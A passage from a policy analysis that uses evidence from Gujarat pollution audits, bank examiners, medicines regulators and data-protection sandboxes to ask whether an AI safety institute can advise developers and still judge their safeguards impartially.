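4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To compare the two systems, the researchers also had the colleges recheck ordinary plants near the end of the second year. The auditors at those plants had been reporting false readings. For airborne particles, they reported only 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

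Across all the pollutants, ordinary auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as being within the limits. The reform reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The study's estimates also allow a rough calculation of how many breaches the auditors reported, which corresponds to the finding rate multiplied by the reporting rate:

| Average across pollutants | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
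|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit according to the colleges | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the limit according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Auditors' figure as a share of the colleges' | 35% | 86% |

The last row is approximate, since an auditor can also report a breach that doesn't exist, but the difference is very large. Better auditors can't explain it, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the reformed one.

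The plants cut pollution in response to the stricter reports. About six months after the final audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at reformed plants than at ordinary plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. The proportion of readings within the limits hardly changed. Part of the average difference comes from a few ordinary plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers cap those readings, the difference falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

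Every reformed plant got all the changes, so the experiment can't show which one had the most effect. The auditors' reported readings rose sharply when accuracy began to affect their pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the researchers introduced the bonus everywhere at once, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the rise. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without rechecks, for example, a plant could still have bribed the auditor assigned to it.

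The experiment tested the effect of changing who picks, pays and checks the auditor. It did not test the effect of giving advice, because auditors under both systems had to recommend ways of controlling pollution. It shows that people who give some advice can still report honestly if their client can't dismiss them and somebody checks their work. But this advice was light and came in the same report as the readings, so the auditors had little earlier work to defend. An engineer who has spent months working on a safeguard with its developer is in a much harder position.

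It is also unclear how well the remedy would work on sincere bias. Auditors who make up a measurement know they are lying and can stop when lying would hurt them, but auditors who honestly misjudge a client don't know what to stop doing. Rechecks would at least reveal these honest mistakes.

### Bank examiners and the banks they know

Bank examiners resemble AISI more than private auditors do, because they work for public authorities and a bank can't simply dismiss them. In a typical American examination, the same examiners both advise the bank and judge it. They review its loans, meet its managers and point out what needs to improve. If the problems are serious, they may negotiate a written promise to fix them or issue a formal order. They also give the bank a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5, which affects what it pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge or open branches.

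The finance professor David Beim (2014) told the Senate that Bill Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked him after the 2008 financial crisis for a study related to risks to the whole financial system. The resulting 2009 review reported that a number of people thought supervisors deferred too much to banks and were therefore less aggressive in finding problems and following them up. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), Beim said that senior officers asked him to remove the remark and that he refused.

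Beim collected these opinions after a disaster that everyone was trying to explain, but they challenge the assumption that closeness at least helps an evaluator find more problems. Supervisors who don't want to upset a bank may avoid the questions that would uncover a problem. The remark about three weeks also suggests that advice was not the main cause. Nobody gives enough advice in that time to have much to defend, so the supervisor was more likely describing a culture that newcomers met when they arrived.

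Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, measured supervisors' leniency directly, using bank ratings from 1996 to 2010. American banks licensed by a state government have both a state and a federal supervisor. To reduce paperwork, the two take turns examining most of the smaller, healthier banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The timing doesn't depend on how well the bank is doing, so neither supervisor should systematically see the same bank in worse condition. If one consistently gives lower marks, the difference must come from the supervisor.

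Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners were more likely to upgrade a bank, which partly cancelled out the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, probably because that rating leaves the most room for discretion. Under federal supervision, banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits, and held more capital to absorb losses.

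The leniency seems to have done harm. States whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones had more bank failures, and the failures cost more to clean up. Banks with a wider gap between their state and federal ratings were also more likely to get into severe trouble later. These findings make it hard to argue that the federal examiners were merely too harsh. In the published version, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) were a little more cautious, and concluded that such inconsistency may make regulation less effective.

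The researchers considered whether the two supervisors might be playing "good cop" and "bad cop", with banks confiding in the gentler one because they feared the other. That would resemble pairing a friendly adviser with a strict judge. They thought it unlikely, partly because state examiners reversed federal downgrades and were most lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when a bank most needs close attention. Supervision had also been stricter when a federal examiner was present at every examination, before the two supervisors began taking turns.

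Two of the main reasons for the state examiners' leniency were concern for the local economy and a shortage of money and skilled staff. The researchers found no evidence that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Advice doesn't explain the difference between state and federal examiners either, since both tell banks what to improve. A national AI institute might face similar pressures if its government saw local developers as important to the economy, or if it had too few experts to challenge them.

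### How low the reporting rate might fall

In the first example of 100 hazards, the evaluator that had advised the developer needed to report about 59% of what it found to match the judge that had not advised it. The auditing and banking evidence gives some idea of whether an evaluator would report that much. Gujarat's ordinary auditors reported roughly 35% of breaches, so an evaluator that behaved like them would do far worse than the uninvolved judge. State bank examiners downgrade banks less often than federal examiners do. If that meant they counted half as many problems as a federal examiner who reported 95%, they would report about 48%, which is also too low. Gujarat's reformed auditors reported 86%, well above the 59% needed.

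Leniency can therefore be severe enough to outweigh a large gain in knowledge. But in Gujarat the worst leniency came from letting plants choose and pay their auditors, and in banking it came from local loyalties and understaffing. The research on consulting fees comes closest to isolating the effect of advice. It found effects ranging from harmful to slightly beneficial, but the advice was always paid for. Advice by itself probably lowers the reporting rate less than these other pressures do. An evaluator with secure funding and access, whose work others check, may be able to advise a developer and still keep its reporting rate above 59%. An evaluator that fears losing access, or wants the developer to succeed for national reasons, could be below 59% before it gives any advice.

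No study described here compared an evaluator's judgements of systems it had advised on with its judgements of otherwise similar systems it had not. An AI institute could try this by randomly assigning advisory work among its teams and having outsiders retest a sample of the verdicts. Retesting would be harder than in Gujarat, where a college could measure the same chimney a few days later with the same equipment. If a second team fails to find a jailbreak, the safeguard may be strong or the team may be less skilled. Two institutes could instead take turns judging each developer's models, as the bank examiners do, and compare how severe their verdicts are over time. But the banking study had 15 years of ratings from banks across the country, and only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the institutes might need many releases before they could tell leniency from chance.

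## Does advice make the product safer or only easier to approve? Evidence from medicines regulation

Medicines regulators often spend years advising a company on how to test a drug, and then decide whether the company may sell it. They face less commercial pressure than auditors, because a company that dislikes its regulator can't hire another one. But they have to judge evidence from trials they helped design.

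### How far the advice binds the regulator

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds formal meetings with companies at set points in a drug's development. The most important meeting usually comes after the second of three phases of human trials, before the company pays for the large phase III trials that should show whether the drug works. The company sends its questions and data in advance, and the FDA records any agreements in its minutes. Under FDA regulations, reviewers must presume that a trial run as agreed had an adequate design, unless a significant scientific development requires otherwise.

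A company can get a firmer commitment through a special protocol assessment. It submits the full plan for a trial, including the endpoint (the outcome that decides whether the drug worked) and the statistical analysis, and the FDA puts its agreement in writing. Once the trial has begun, the FDA can change the terms only if the company consents or a senior official finds that a substantial scientific issue essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness has emerged since. The agreement covers only the design, so it doesn't help a drug that fails the trial.

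In 2013 the FDA used this exception against Amarin, the maker of the fish-oil drug Vascepa. Amarin's trial tested whether Vascepa lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, in people already taking statins. The trial met its agreed endpoint, but large trials of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevented heart attacks, and the FDA withdrew the agreement. Amarin had to wait for a much larger trial, which found that Vascepa reduced heart attacks and strokes, and the FDA approved the drug for that purpose in 2019. In this case, at least, the FDA was willing to abandon advice it had given in writing.

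The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which recommends whether the European Commission should authorise a drug, also advises companies on designing their trials, for a fee. The European Ombudsman's *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR*, which closed an investigation of this practice, explains that this "scientific advice" binds neither the company nor EMA. Even so, companies had obtained it for about two-thirds of the medicines they submitted. Many requests come late in development. *Scientific advice and its impact on marketing authorisation application reviews* (Regnstrom, 2017) reported that 56% of the requests in 2016 concerned medicines in phase III.

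### Did the companies that followed the advice do better?

EMA told the Ombudsman that companies that follow its advice have a better chance of approval. The main evidence comes from Hofer, Jakobsson and Zafiropoulos (2015), who examined 232 applications from 2008 to 2012 in *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency*. They counted a company as following the advice if it complied on the main endpoint, the treatment it compared the drug with, and the statistical methods. They could check this for 118 of the 143 applications that had received relevant advice.

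| Applications, 2008–2012 | Number | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant advice (by subtraction) | 89 | 70% |
| Received advice | 143 | 74% |
| Followed the advice | 88 | 84% |
| Did not follow the advice | 30 | 43% |

The gap between companies that followed the advice and those that ignored it is 41 percentage points, but the gap between companies that received advice and those that didn't is only four. Companies that ignored advice also did much worse than companies that received none. Advice on trial design is unlikely to make a trial worse, so the companies that ignored it probably had weaker drugs or less money to begin with. EMA's assessors may also have been harder on companies that had rejected their colleagues' advice.

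Companies brought 118 trial designs to EMA, whose advisers found 79 of them unacceptable. Fifty of those 79 companies changed their plans to comply, and 86% of them won approval, about the same as companies whose designs had been acceptable from the start. Of the 29 that didn't comply, only 41% won approval. This is the study's most persuasive comparison because all 79 companies started with a design the advisers found unacceptable. But a company that could afford a longer trial or a tougher comparison may have been stronger in other ways too.

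The study's figures on major objections, the serious problems that assessors raise during a review, also suggest that it was. Applications that had followed the advice drew an average of 5.2 major objections, while the others drew 9.6. More than half of that difference came from objections about the drug's quality and its preclinical (laboratory and animal) studies, which a better endpoint for a human trial couldn't have fixed. Some companies may have had separate advice on those subjects, but a simpler explanation is that well-run companies make fewer mistakes of every kind. An earlier study of European applications (Regnstrom and colleagues, 2010) found that larger companies were more likely to win approval.

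A little arithmetic shows that the advice might have had no effect at all. Suppose that strong companies win approval 95% of the time and weak ones 30%, whatever EMA tells them. If strong companies make up 83% of those that follow the advice and 20% of those that don't, the approval rates are

0.83 × 95% + 0.17 × 30% = 84%

0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 30% = 43%,

which are the rates in the study. Sorting as sharp as this seems unlikely, so the advice probably did some good, but the study can't show how much.

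A higher approval rate would not prove that patients were better off. *EMA Says Complying With its Scientific Advice Raises Likelihood of Approval* (Mezher, 2015) reports that EMA's own staff wrote the study of its advice, and that EMA both gave the advice and made the judgements that the study counts as success. Approval might be more likely because the trials produced better evidence, because the companies had learned what assessors liked to see, or because the assessors were lenient towards trials that their colleagues had endorsed.

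Approval rates can also obscure the value of the most useful advice. A well-designed trial makes a good drug more likely to succeed and a useless one more likely to fail. If EMA persuades a company to measure survival instead of tumour size, and the drug turns out not to prolong life, the advice has protected patients, but the study would count the rejected application as a failure. A fairer test would follow approved drugs for years and compare how often regulators had to withdraw them or restrict their use.

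### Aducanumab

The best-known case of advice that seems to have gone wrong is the FDA's work with Biogen on aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. Aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. When more data came in, one trial suggested that a high dose slowed patients' decline by 22%, while the other still showed no benefit.

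Biogen took these results to the FDA, and the two spent months analysing them together. They jointly wrote the briefing document for the FDA's advisory committee, a panel of outside experts. Companies and the FDA usually write separate documents, so the experts can compare the company's case with the agency's criticisms. The FDA's clinical reviewers used the joint document to praise the successful trial, although an FDA statistician disagreed in a separate review.

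In November 2020 the FDA asked the committee whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, through a faster route that allows approval based on an indirect sign of benefit, in this case the removal of amyloid. The FDA had not asked the committee about using that route, and three members resigned after the approval.

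In December 2022, staff of two House of Representatives committees reported that the FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges in the year from July 2019, and that the FDA had failed to document its contacts properly. They called the relationship atypical and the joint briefing document inappropriate. They also criticised the FDA for reviewing the drug under its ordinary procedure for nine months, then switching to the faster route after three weeks of consideration. The FDA's internal review, however, found no evidence that the contacts before Biogen's application had been inappropriate in the circumstances.

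This collaboration can be partly defended. The FDA said it needs frequent contact with companies to have enough information to make decisions. Two nearly identical trials had given conflicting results, no approved drug slowed the disease, and Biogen's scientists knew the data better than anyone. Later evidence also made the FDA's reliance on amyloid reduction look more reasonable. In 2023 the FDA gave full approval to lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, after a trial in which it slowed patients' decline by 27% compared with a placebo. But that result doesn't show that aducanumab worked, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 without completing the further trial that the FDA had required.

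The EMA's committee considered the same two trials and recommended against approval in December 2021. The two agencies have different rules on accepting indirect evidence, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the FDA was biased. No one can tell whether separate FDA staff would have rejected the drug.

The timing of the help matters more than the number of meetings. When a regulator and a company agree on an endpoint before a trial, neither knows whether the choice will favour the drug. The FDA did much of its work with Biogen after both had seen the results, when every choice of analysis made the drug look better or worse. By then, advice could no longer improve the trials, only affect how people interpreted them.

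### The same experts as advisers and assessors

In Europe the dispute has been about individual experts who both advise on a drug and assess it. The same EMA committee formally adopts the advice to companies and the opinions on their drugs. A 24-member working party drafts the advice, and two of its members, called coordinators, lead the work on each request. When the company later applies for approval, the committee appoints two rapporteurs to lead the assessment. EMA allowed a coordinator to become a rapporteur for the same drug, which happened in about 10% of evaluations in 2017 and 2018. In one case each year, both rapporteurs had been coordinators.

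Emily O'Reilly, whose job as European Ombudsman was to examine how EU institutions behave, opened an inquiry into this practice in 2017. Rapporteurs write the draft that the rest of the committee discusses, so their views can shape the debate. O'Reilly thought that people who had given specific advice would naturally be reluctant to take a different view later, and that the public might suspect bias even where there was none.

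EMA replied that the committee decides collectively and that its own staff already work in separate sections. It also argued that qualified experts are scarce in some areas of medicine, so barring them from either role could harm public health. Its director, Guido Rasi, had also argued in 2017 that early contact gives the people who will evaluate a medicine an overview of its development, so they can assess it more efficiently (quoted in Pink Sheet's *EMA Argues Pre-Submission Activities Under Ombudsman's Radar Are A Legal Requirement*). Nearly all the national regulators and companies that O'Reilly consulted thought the existing safeguards were adequate.

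Many academics and civil society groups disagreed. They feared that experts would feel they had to stick to their advice to protect their reputations, even after the evidence had changed. *EMA's opaque advice to drug companies* (2018), published by the medical journal Prescrire, argued that a public regulator should set trial standards in detailed public guidelines instead of advising each company confidentially. Public guidelines would give every company the same help, and no individual adviser would have confidential advice to defend, but guidelines can't anticipate every new kind of drug.

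O'Reilly closed the inquiry in July 2019 without identifying any medicine that EMA had judged wrongly because of its advice. She suggested that EMA separate advisers from assessors "to the greatest extent possible" and ensure that at least one of the two rapporteurs had played no prominent role in advising on the drug. If EMA had to appoint a former coordinator, she suggested that it publish its reasons. She also wanted it to publish a log of its advice for each approved drug, with the names of the experts involved.

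EMA accepted most of this in November. Mezher (2019), in *EMA to Implement Ombudsman’s Recommendations on Avoiding Bias*, reports that the agency agreed to record who led the advice, take that into account when appointing rapporteurs, and publish the log with the coordinators' names. It kept an exception for cases that needed a particular expert, but said its procedures should still ensure that one rapporteur was new to the drug. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman inquiry strengthens transparency and objectivity of EMA's assessment of new medicines* (2019) welcomed the changes. Applied Clinical Trials' *No End in Sight to European Debates About Drug Firms’ Influence* (2019) had predicted that the Ombudsman's decision would not fully satisfy people who thought the evaluators were too close to the industry.

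The 10% figure supports arguments both for and against a firewall. Overlaps were uncommon, so the old system may have done little harm. But EMA had evidently managed to find other rapporteurs about nine times out of ten without a rule, so a firewall with an exception for rare expertise should be easy for it to follow. The firewall is also narrow, because it separates only the people who lead the two jobs. The committee still adopts both the advice and the final opinion.

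### What the European reform left out

In 2024 the European Parliament voted by 488 to 67, with 34 abstentions, for a version of the EU's pharmaceutical reform that would have required the separation wherever possible. According to the summary on Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, this version would also have required at least one rapporteur who had taken no part in any activity before the application. That was stricter than O'Reilly's suggestion, which ruled out only a prominent role.

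The final compromise with national governments dropped this requirement from the articles on advice, committees and rapporteurs. The compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), does require EMA to publish the key areas of its advice, minus commercial secrets, once the EU has decided on a drug. It also bars experts from assessing a drug if they have financial or other interests in the industry that could affect their impartiality, but having advised a company on EMA's behalf does not count as such an interest.

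EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), an announcement from a European network for research on children's medicines, reports that Parliament approved the reform on 25 November 2026. The reform enters into force on 23 December, and most of it will apply from December 2028. Unless the negotiators' text changed after February, the reform will give the public a legal right to learn what EMA advised on, but it will leave the separation of advisers from assessors to EMA's internal procedures, which a future director could relax.

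The reform offers a way to use scarce experts without letting them decide. In exceptional cases, an expert with a disqualifying interest may give EMA written or oral observations, but must stay out of the discussion and the decision. EMA could treat former advisers the same way. The rapporteurs would learn what the advisers knew, but the advisers would have no vote on whether their own advice had been good.

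### What an AI evaluator could borrow

The easiest practice to copy is agreeing on the test before anyone sees the results. AISI and a developer could settle in advance how many hours skilled testers would spend attacking a safeguard, what tools they would have and what would count as failure. That would make it harder for AISI to be lenient and for the developer to argue that a jailbreak didn't matter. Like the FDA, AISI would need an exception for new science, and would probably use it more often, because a new method of attack can make a test obsolete within months.

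Once it has results, AISI should report them separately from the developer. The public has learned some of AISI's conclusions from OpenAI's own publications, and so was a little like the advisory committee reading a joint briefing. A short statement written by AISI alone, including any disagreement among its testers, would avoid this problem with almost no extra work.

Advice on endpoints is harder to transfer to AI. A developer that knows a test can train its model to pass it, which a drug company can't do with a trial endpoint, so an AI evaluator should agree only on the kind of test and the passing mark. Drug trials can also measure what patients care about, such as survival, but no trial can count the biological attacks that a safeguard prevents. AI testers therefore have to use indirect measures, and the FDA's experience with triglycerides and amyloid shows how much people can disagree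 about those.

The largest difference between medicines regulation and AI evaluation is that medicines need legal approval before they can be sold. Under the 2023 proposal for the EU reform, reproduced by EU Monitor, a company may sell a listed medicine only after the EU has authorised it. The company has to supply the proof, so it gains from asking early what proof the regulator will want. This is why so many companies seek advice from a body that can reject their product. A developer that needs no approval from AISI can avoid both its advice and its judgement by not working with it.

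The evidence from EMA doesn't show that developers would confide just as freely if AISI could block a release. Drug companies mostly ask EMA about plans for trials, and asking whether an endpoint is acceptable reveals much less than admitting that a safeguard has failed.

EMA's rule about two rapporteurs could suit an AI institute with few experts. One lead assessor could be someone who had advised the developer, and the other someone new to the system, with neither able to remove the other's findings from the verdict. In the earlier example of 100 hazards, a lenient adviser counted 40 and a newcomer 47.5. If their reports overlapped only by chance, the two together would count

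100 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.525) = 68.5.

Two newcomers working independently would count about 72, so replacing one of them with the adviser helps only if the adviser reports more than about 59% of what they find, the same break-even rate as before. But the institute would then need only one newcomer for each model. The newcomer might defer to the adviser, who would have spent months on the system, so the institute should have each of them write up their findings before they discuss them.

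## Will firms confide in an authority that can fine them? Evidence from data protection and fintech sandboxes

Unlike a drug company planning a trial, a company that asks a data-protection authority for advice may have to reveal that its product breaks the law, and the officials it tells have colleagues who can fine it. Authorities in Britain, Norway and France have invited organisations to seek such advice in sandboxes, and many have applied.

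### One law for advice and fines

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. Norway also applies it, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. Article 57 requires each national authority to enforce the law, handle complaints and advise organisations on risky uses of personal data. Article 58 lets the same authority investigate, order changes, ban a use of data and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

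Article 36 of the GDPR combines advice and enforcement in a single procedure. An organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts using personal data if its assessment shows a high risk that it can't reduce. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it must give written advice, normally within eight weeks, and may also use any of its Article 58 powers, including a ban. But the organisation does the assessment itself, so a company that would rather not talk to the authority can conclude that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

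The threat of a fine is real. In December 2021, Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner for giving users' data to advertisers without a valid legal basis. CMS reports that an appeals board upheld the fine in 2023.

### Three promises to participants

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) offers participants in its sandbox "comfort from enforcement". Under the ICO's *Sandbox terms and conditions*, a participant that accidentally breaks the law while developing or testing its product will probably escape enforcement if it tried to reduce the risks, reports the breach immediately, follows the ICO's advice, stops the unlawful activity and deals promptly with any concerns. The ICO also takes a participant's cooperation into account after the participant leaves the sandbox. But enforcement becomes more likely if the ICO learns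 that the participant withheld information that would have changed the ICO's assessment.

Under these terms, a company fares better if it admits problems than if it hides them. The burden on the company is also fairly light, because the product must be unlaunched or about to expand greatly, so stopping usually means pausing a test. A company whose product already has a million users would lose much more by stopping.

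The ICO is less clear about who can see the files. *During the Sandbox* states that sandbox staff will share information about a participant's product with colleagues only where their sandbox work requires it or their duty of confidentiality allows it. But under the terms, the ICO can disclose confidential information to fulfil any of its functions, and its enforcement could concern problems that came to light in the sandbox. A cautious lawyer would probably advise a client to assume that investigators might see everything.

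France's data protection authority, CNIL, offers no leniency but much more secrecy. CNIL's *Charte d'accompagnement des professionnels* (2021), which counts the sandbox as a form of support, warns that advice doesn't protect anyone from a later complaint or penalty, but promises a "parfaite étanchéité" (perfect seal) between the advisers and the staff who inspect and punish. The seal covers only what the organisation submitted for advice, and organisations can't use the advice to legitimise past or current breaches. A separate five-member panel, which CNIL's president doesn't chair, imposes penalties, according to a record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

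CNIL therefore keeps its advisers and inspectors separate in both their files and their chain of command. Its charter contains no exception for serious dangers like the one in American workplace consultation, so if a company admitted a flaw to the advisers, CNIL's inspectors would still have to find it themselves.

Datatilsynet describes its sandbox as free guidance "in exchange for full openness about the assessments that are made" (Datatilsynet). It can't exempt anyone from the law, but it tells participants that it doesn't intend to take corrective measures against them during the project. *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (Stenstadvold, Eriksen and Markussen, 2023), which Datatilsynet commissioned, found that staff who normally carry out inspections also work in the sandbox and have trouble adjusting to the role of helper. An early Datatilsynet presentation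 listed an informal inspection among the sandbox's services, to show participants what the authority might demand of them.

| | ICO (Britain) | Datatilsynet (Norway) | CNIL (France) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Organisations of any size developing innovative products under UK law | Projects that benefit people or society, at first only those involving AI | Usually three projects on the theme of each call, such as health or AI in public services |
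| Promise about enforcement | Unlikely after an accidental breach if the participant reports it, stops and cooperates | No corrective measures intended during the project | None |
| Barrier between advisers and investigators | A duty of confidentiality with broad exceptions | Some staff do both jobs | Inspectors do not receive material submitted for advice |
| What the authority publishes | The participant's name, a short description and an exit report | The project plan and a detailed exit report | Lessons for other organisations |

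A company may also stay silent because what it tells the regulator could become public, and it may fear its competitors and customers as much as the regulator. The ICO lets participants comment on a draft of their exit report but has the final say on its contents. Freedom of information law can also expose documents. For example, the ICO's disclosure log includes a redacted letter from the ICO to the Gambling Commission about the sandbox.

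### What Norwegian officials said about their two roles

The most detailed study of how officials combine advice with enforcement is *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025). Paul and Åm interviewed three Datatilsynet officials between August and October 2024, and analysed the authority's annual reports, transcripts of its seminars, and the plans and exit reports of its sandbox projects. There had been 16 projects by the end of 2024, each usually lasting three to six months.

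Datatilsynet's officials insisted that the sandbox was not a compliance check. One said that before it existed, they had kept their distance from people who wanted guidance and had been stricter. In the sandbox they looked for a lawful way to build the product, and participants were free to ignore their recommendations. But Datatilsynet accepted no responsibility for any later breach and could still enforce the law against a participant.

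The officials thought guidance and enforcement strengthened each other. They hoped that seeing how organisations handle data would teach them what to ask during inspections, although they gave no example. They also worried about the time sandbox work took. In 2023 Datatilsynet had 68 staff for more than 4,200 new cases and 119 inspections, and one official said the sandbox meant leaving some enforcement undone.

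Participants sometimes revealed awkward facts. According to one official, discussions could show that work already done on a system didn't comply with the GDPR, and people needed to trust each other to talk about this openly. But the officials said nothing "horrific" had emerged, partly because most projects were at an early stage. They had also turned away projects that were clearly illegal.

Working as partners seems to have affected how the officials delivered bad news. Norway's police college was developing PrevBot, a tool to detect adults grooming children in online chatrooms. Datatilsynet said openly that there was no legal basis for training it on live chats. But the discussion of whether the college could use old criminal cases ran to 10 to 12 pages, and officials described the answer as closer to "do it this way" than to yes or no.

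Another project came from NAV, the national welfare administration, which wanted to predict how long people would be on sick leave. Datatilsynet concluded that NAV lacked a sufficient legal basis for using people's data to develop the tool, and recommended creating such a basis. An official told Paul and Åm that the authority would press the ministry to change laws that hindered innovation. Paul and Åm see a conflict of roles, because a privacy regulator was treating privacy law as an obstacle.

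It may be less serious than it sounds. A regulator can legitimately ask Parliament for a clearer law, and Datatilsynet published its unfavourable conclusion about the existing one. In the terms used earlier, its reporting rate stayed high even if its tone softened. After another project on Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology decided not to introduce the system fully.

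Paul and Åm's evidence is better evidence of what officials thought than of how candid participants were. None of the three interviewees came from a participating organisation, and people who work on a programme have reason to think well of it. Thirteen of the 16 projects had some connection with public services. A university or hospital has less to lose by being open than a company with competitors, and the officials thought Norwegians' trust in the public sector helped people speak openly.

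The threat of punishment was also remote. One official said, "When we're finished with a project, we're finished with the project." Another thought later enforcement was fairly unlikely because there were so few resources for inspections. If participants shared that view, their openness shows how people behave towards an authority that could fine them but probably won't.

### The financial sandbox and its investors

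Financial regulators had made stronger promises to firms before the privacy authorities opened their sandboxes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) launched the first sandbox for financial technology, or fintech, in May 2016. It was open to licensed firms, firms seeking a licence and technology companies serving the financial industry, according to Nabil (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes*. By November 2020, 57 jurisdictions had created or announced their own fintech sandboxes.

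The FCA had three ways to reduce a firm's legal risk during a test. It could give individual guidance on how a rule applied, and a firm that followed the guidance could expect the FCA to stand by that guidance. It could waive or modify one of its own rules, but not an Act of Parliament. Where neither was possible, it could promise in a letter not to take enforcement action over the test. The letter protected only firms that dealt openly with the FCA, kept to the agreed test and treated customers fairly, and it didn't stop customers from suing.

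A letter of this kind is a firmer promise than the ICO's comfort, because the firm knows before the test begins what the regulator will tolerate. But it covers only the test, so it doesn't protect a firm that discovers a flaw in a product it already sells. Such promises also depend on the regulator's continuing interest. Nabil reports that America's Consumer Financial Protection Bureau let a similar programme of no-action letters expire in 2022 after a change of administration.

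*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), by Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche, examines what happened to firms that entered the FCA's sandbox. The FCA admitted firms in successive groups, so the economists could compare those already in the sandbox with those yet to enter. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any capital rose by half. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents. The economists think the sandbox helped by reducing regulatory costs and giving investors better information about the firms.

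These are good results for an innovation policy, but funding and survival don't measure safety or candour. Investors can't see what a firm told the FCA in private, so a firm that hid a flaw might raise money as easily as one that admitted it. A firm can also survive by selling a product that harms its customers. To measure candour, researchers would need to know which problems the firms volunteered and which the FCA or the public discovered later.

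The results do suggest that investors treat admission to a sandbox as a favourable judgement. If so, a regulator that intends only to advise is also judging, and a firm has another reason to stay on good terms with it. The ICO tries to prevent this by forbidding participants to describe their products as ICO-approved. But participants could once ask for a "statement of regulatory comfort" when they left, described in the ICO's *What will be included in our bespoke Sandbox plan?*. Where possible, the statement would confirm that the ICO had seen no sign that the product would break data-protection law.

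Such a statement relies on information the company chose to provide, so it's most useful to a company that has left something out. The ICO reduced the risk by limiting the statement to that information and to the product as it stood in the sandbox. A customer who saw only the ICO's name might not notice those limits. AISI would face the same problem if a developer advertised that AISI had tested its safeguards.

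### Facebook and the Irish regulator

Facebook's dealings with Ireland's Data Protection Commission show another danger in private advice. Facebook's European headquarters is in Dublin, so the commission takes the lead in enforcing the GDPR against it. The two held meetings before the GDPR took effect, while Facebook was preparing to comply. Facebook then stopped relying on users' consent to show them personalised advertising. It argued that the advertising was part of the service it had contracted to provide to anyone who accepted its terms.

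The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed a complaint against Facebook on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect. It alleged that Facebook was forcing users to consent to the use of their personal data. noyb later accused Ireland's Data Protection Commission of helping Facebook develop the arrangement in meetings between the two. The commission denied ever approving it.

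In October 2021 noyb published the commission's draft decision. The commission accepted that Facebook could in principle rely on its contract with users, but found that Facebook hadn't explained this to them clearly enough, and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million. Other European authorities objected, and the dispute went to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit. The board rejected the contract argument and required a larger fine.

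In January 2023 the Irish commission announced fines totalling €390 million against Facebook's parent company, Meta, with €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram, which had made the same argument. The Facebook fine was about six to seven and a half times what the commission had first proposed.

That gap looks like a result of the self-review threat, but there are other explanations. Part of the increase was for conduct that the commission hadn't considered a breach, and it may have interpreted the law differently. Ireland's economy also depends heavily on American technology companies, so the commission may have been lenient for local reasons, as America's state bank examiners were. Only a full record of the meetings could show whether officials had encouraged the arrangement or only heard about it.

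The case is poor evidence that the power to fine keeps companies silent. Facebook talked to the commission about a plan it hoped the commission would accept, and the prospect of large fines gave it a good reason to talk. The danger was that private conversations could make the commission more sympathetic to Facebook, or at least make the public suspect that they had. A board of outsiders protected the public, since its members had not attended the meetings and could overrule the commission.

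### The companies that stay away

All the sandbox evidence comes from organisations that chose to apply and that an authority admitted. Suppose that 100 companies want legal advice about a new product, and 40 of them know of a flaw that could lead to a fine. If half of the other 60 apply but only four of the 40 do, the authority will see 34 companies, and only about 12% of them will know of such a flaw. Its officials may find all 34 honest, but they will not hear from the 36 companies that knew of a flaw and did not apply.

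Some evidence suggests that fear keeps companies away from sandboxes, but most of it comes from people who want regulators to promise leniency. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank with corporate members, wrote in *Regulatory Sandboxes in Data Protection* (2019) that companies would worry about confidentiality and enforcement. It repeated the point in *Learning from Practice* (2025), after interviews and a discussion with regulators, participants and others, and added the fear of bad publicity and of losing a lead over competitors. CIPL gives no figures for how many companies each fear deterred.

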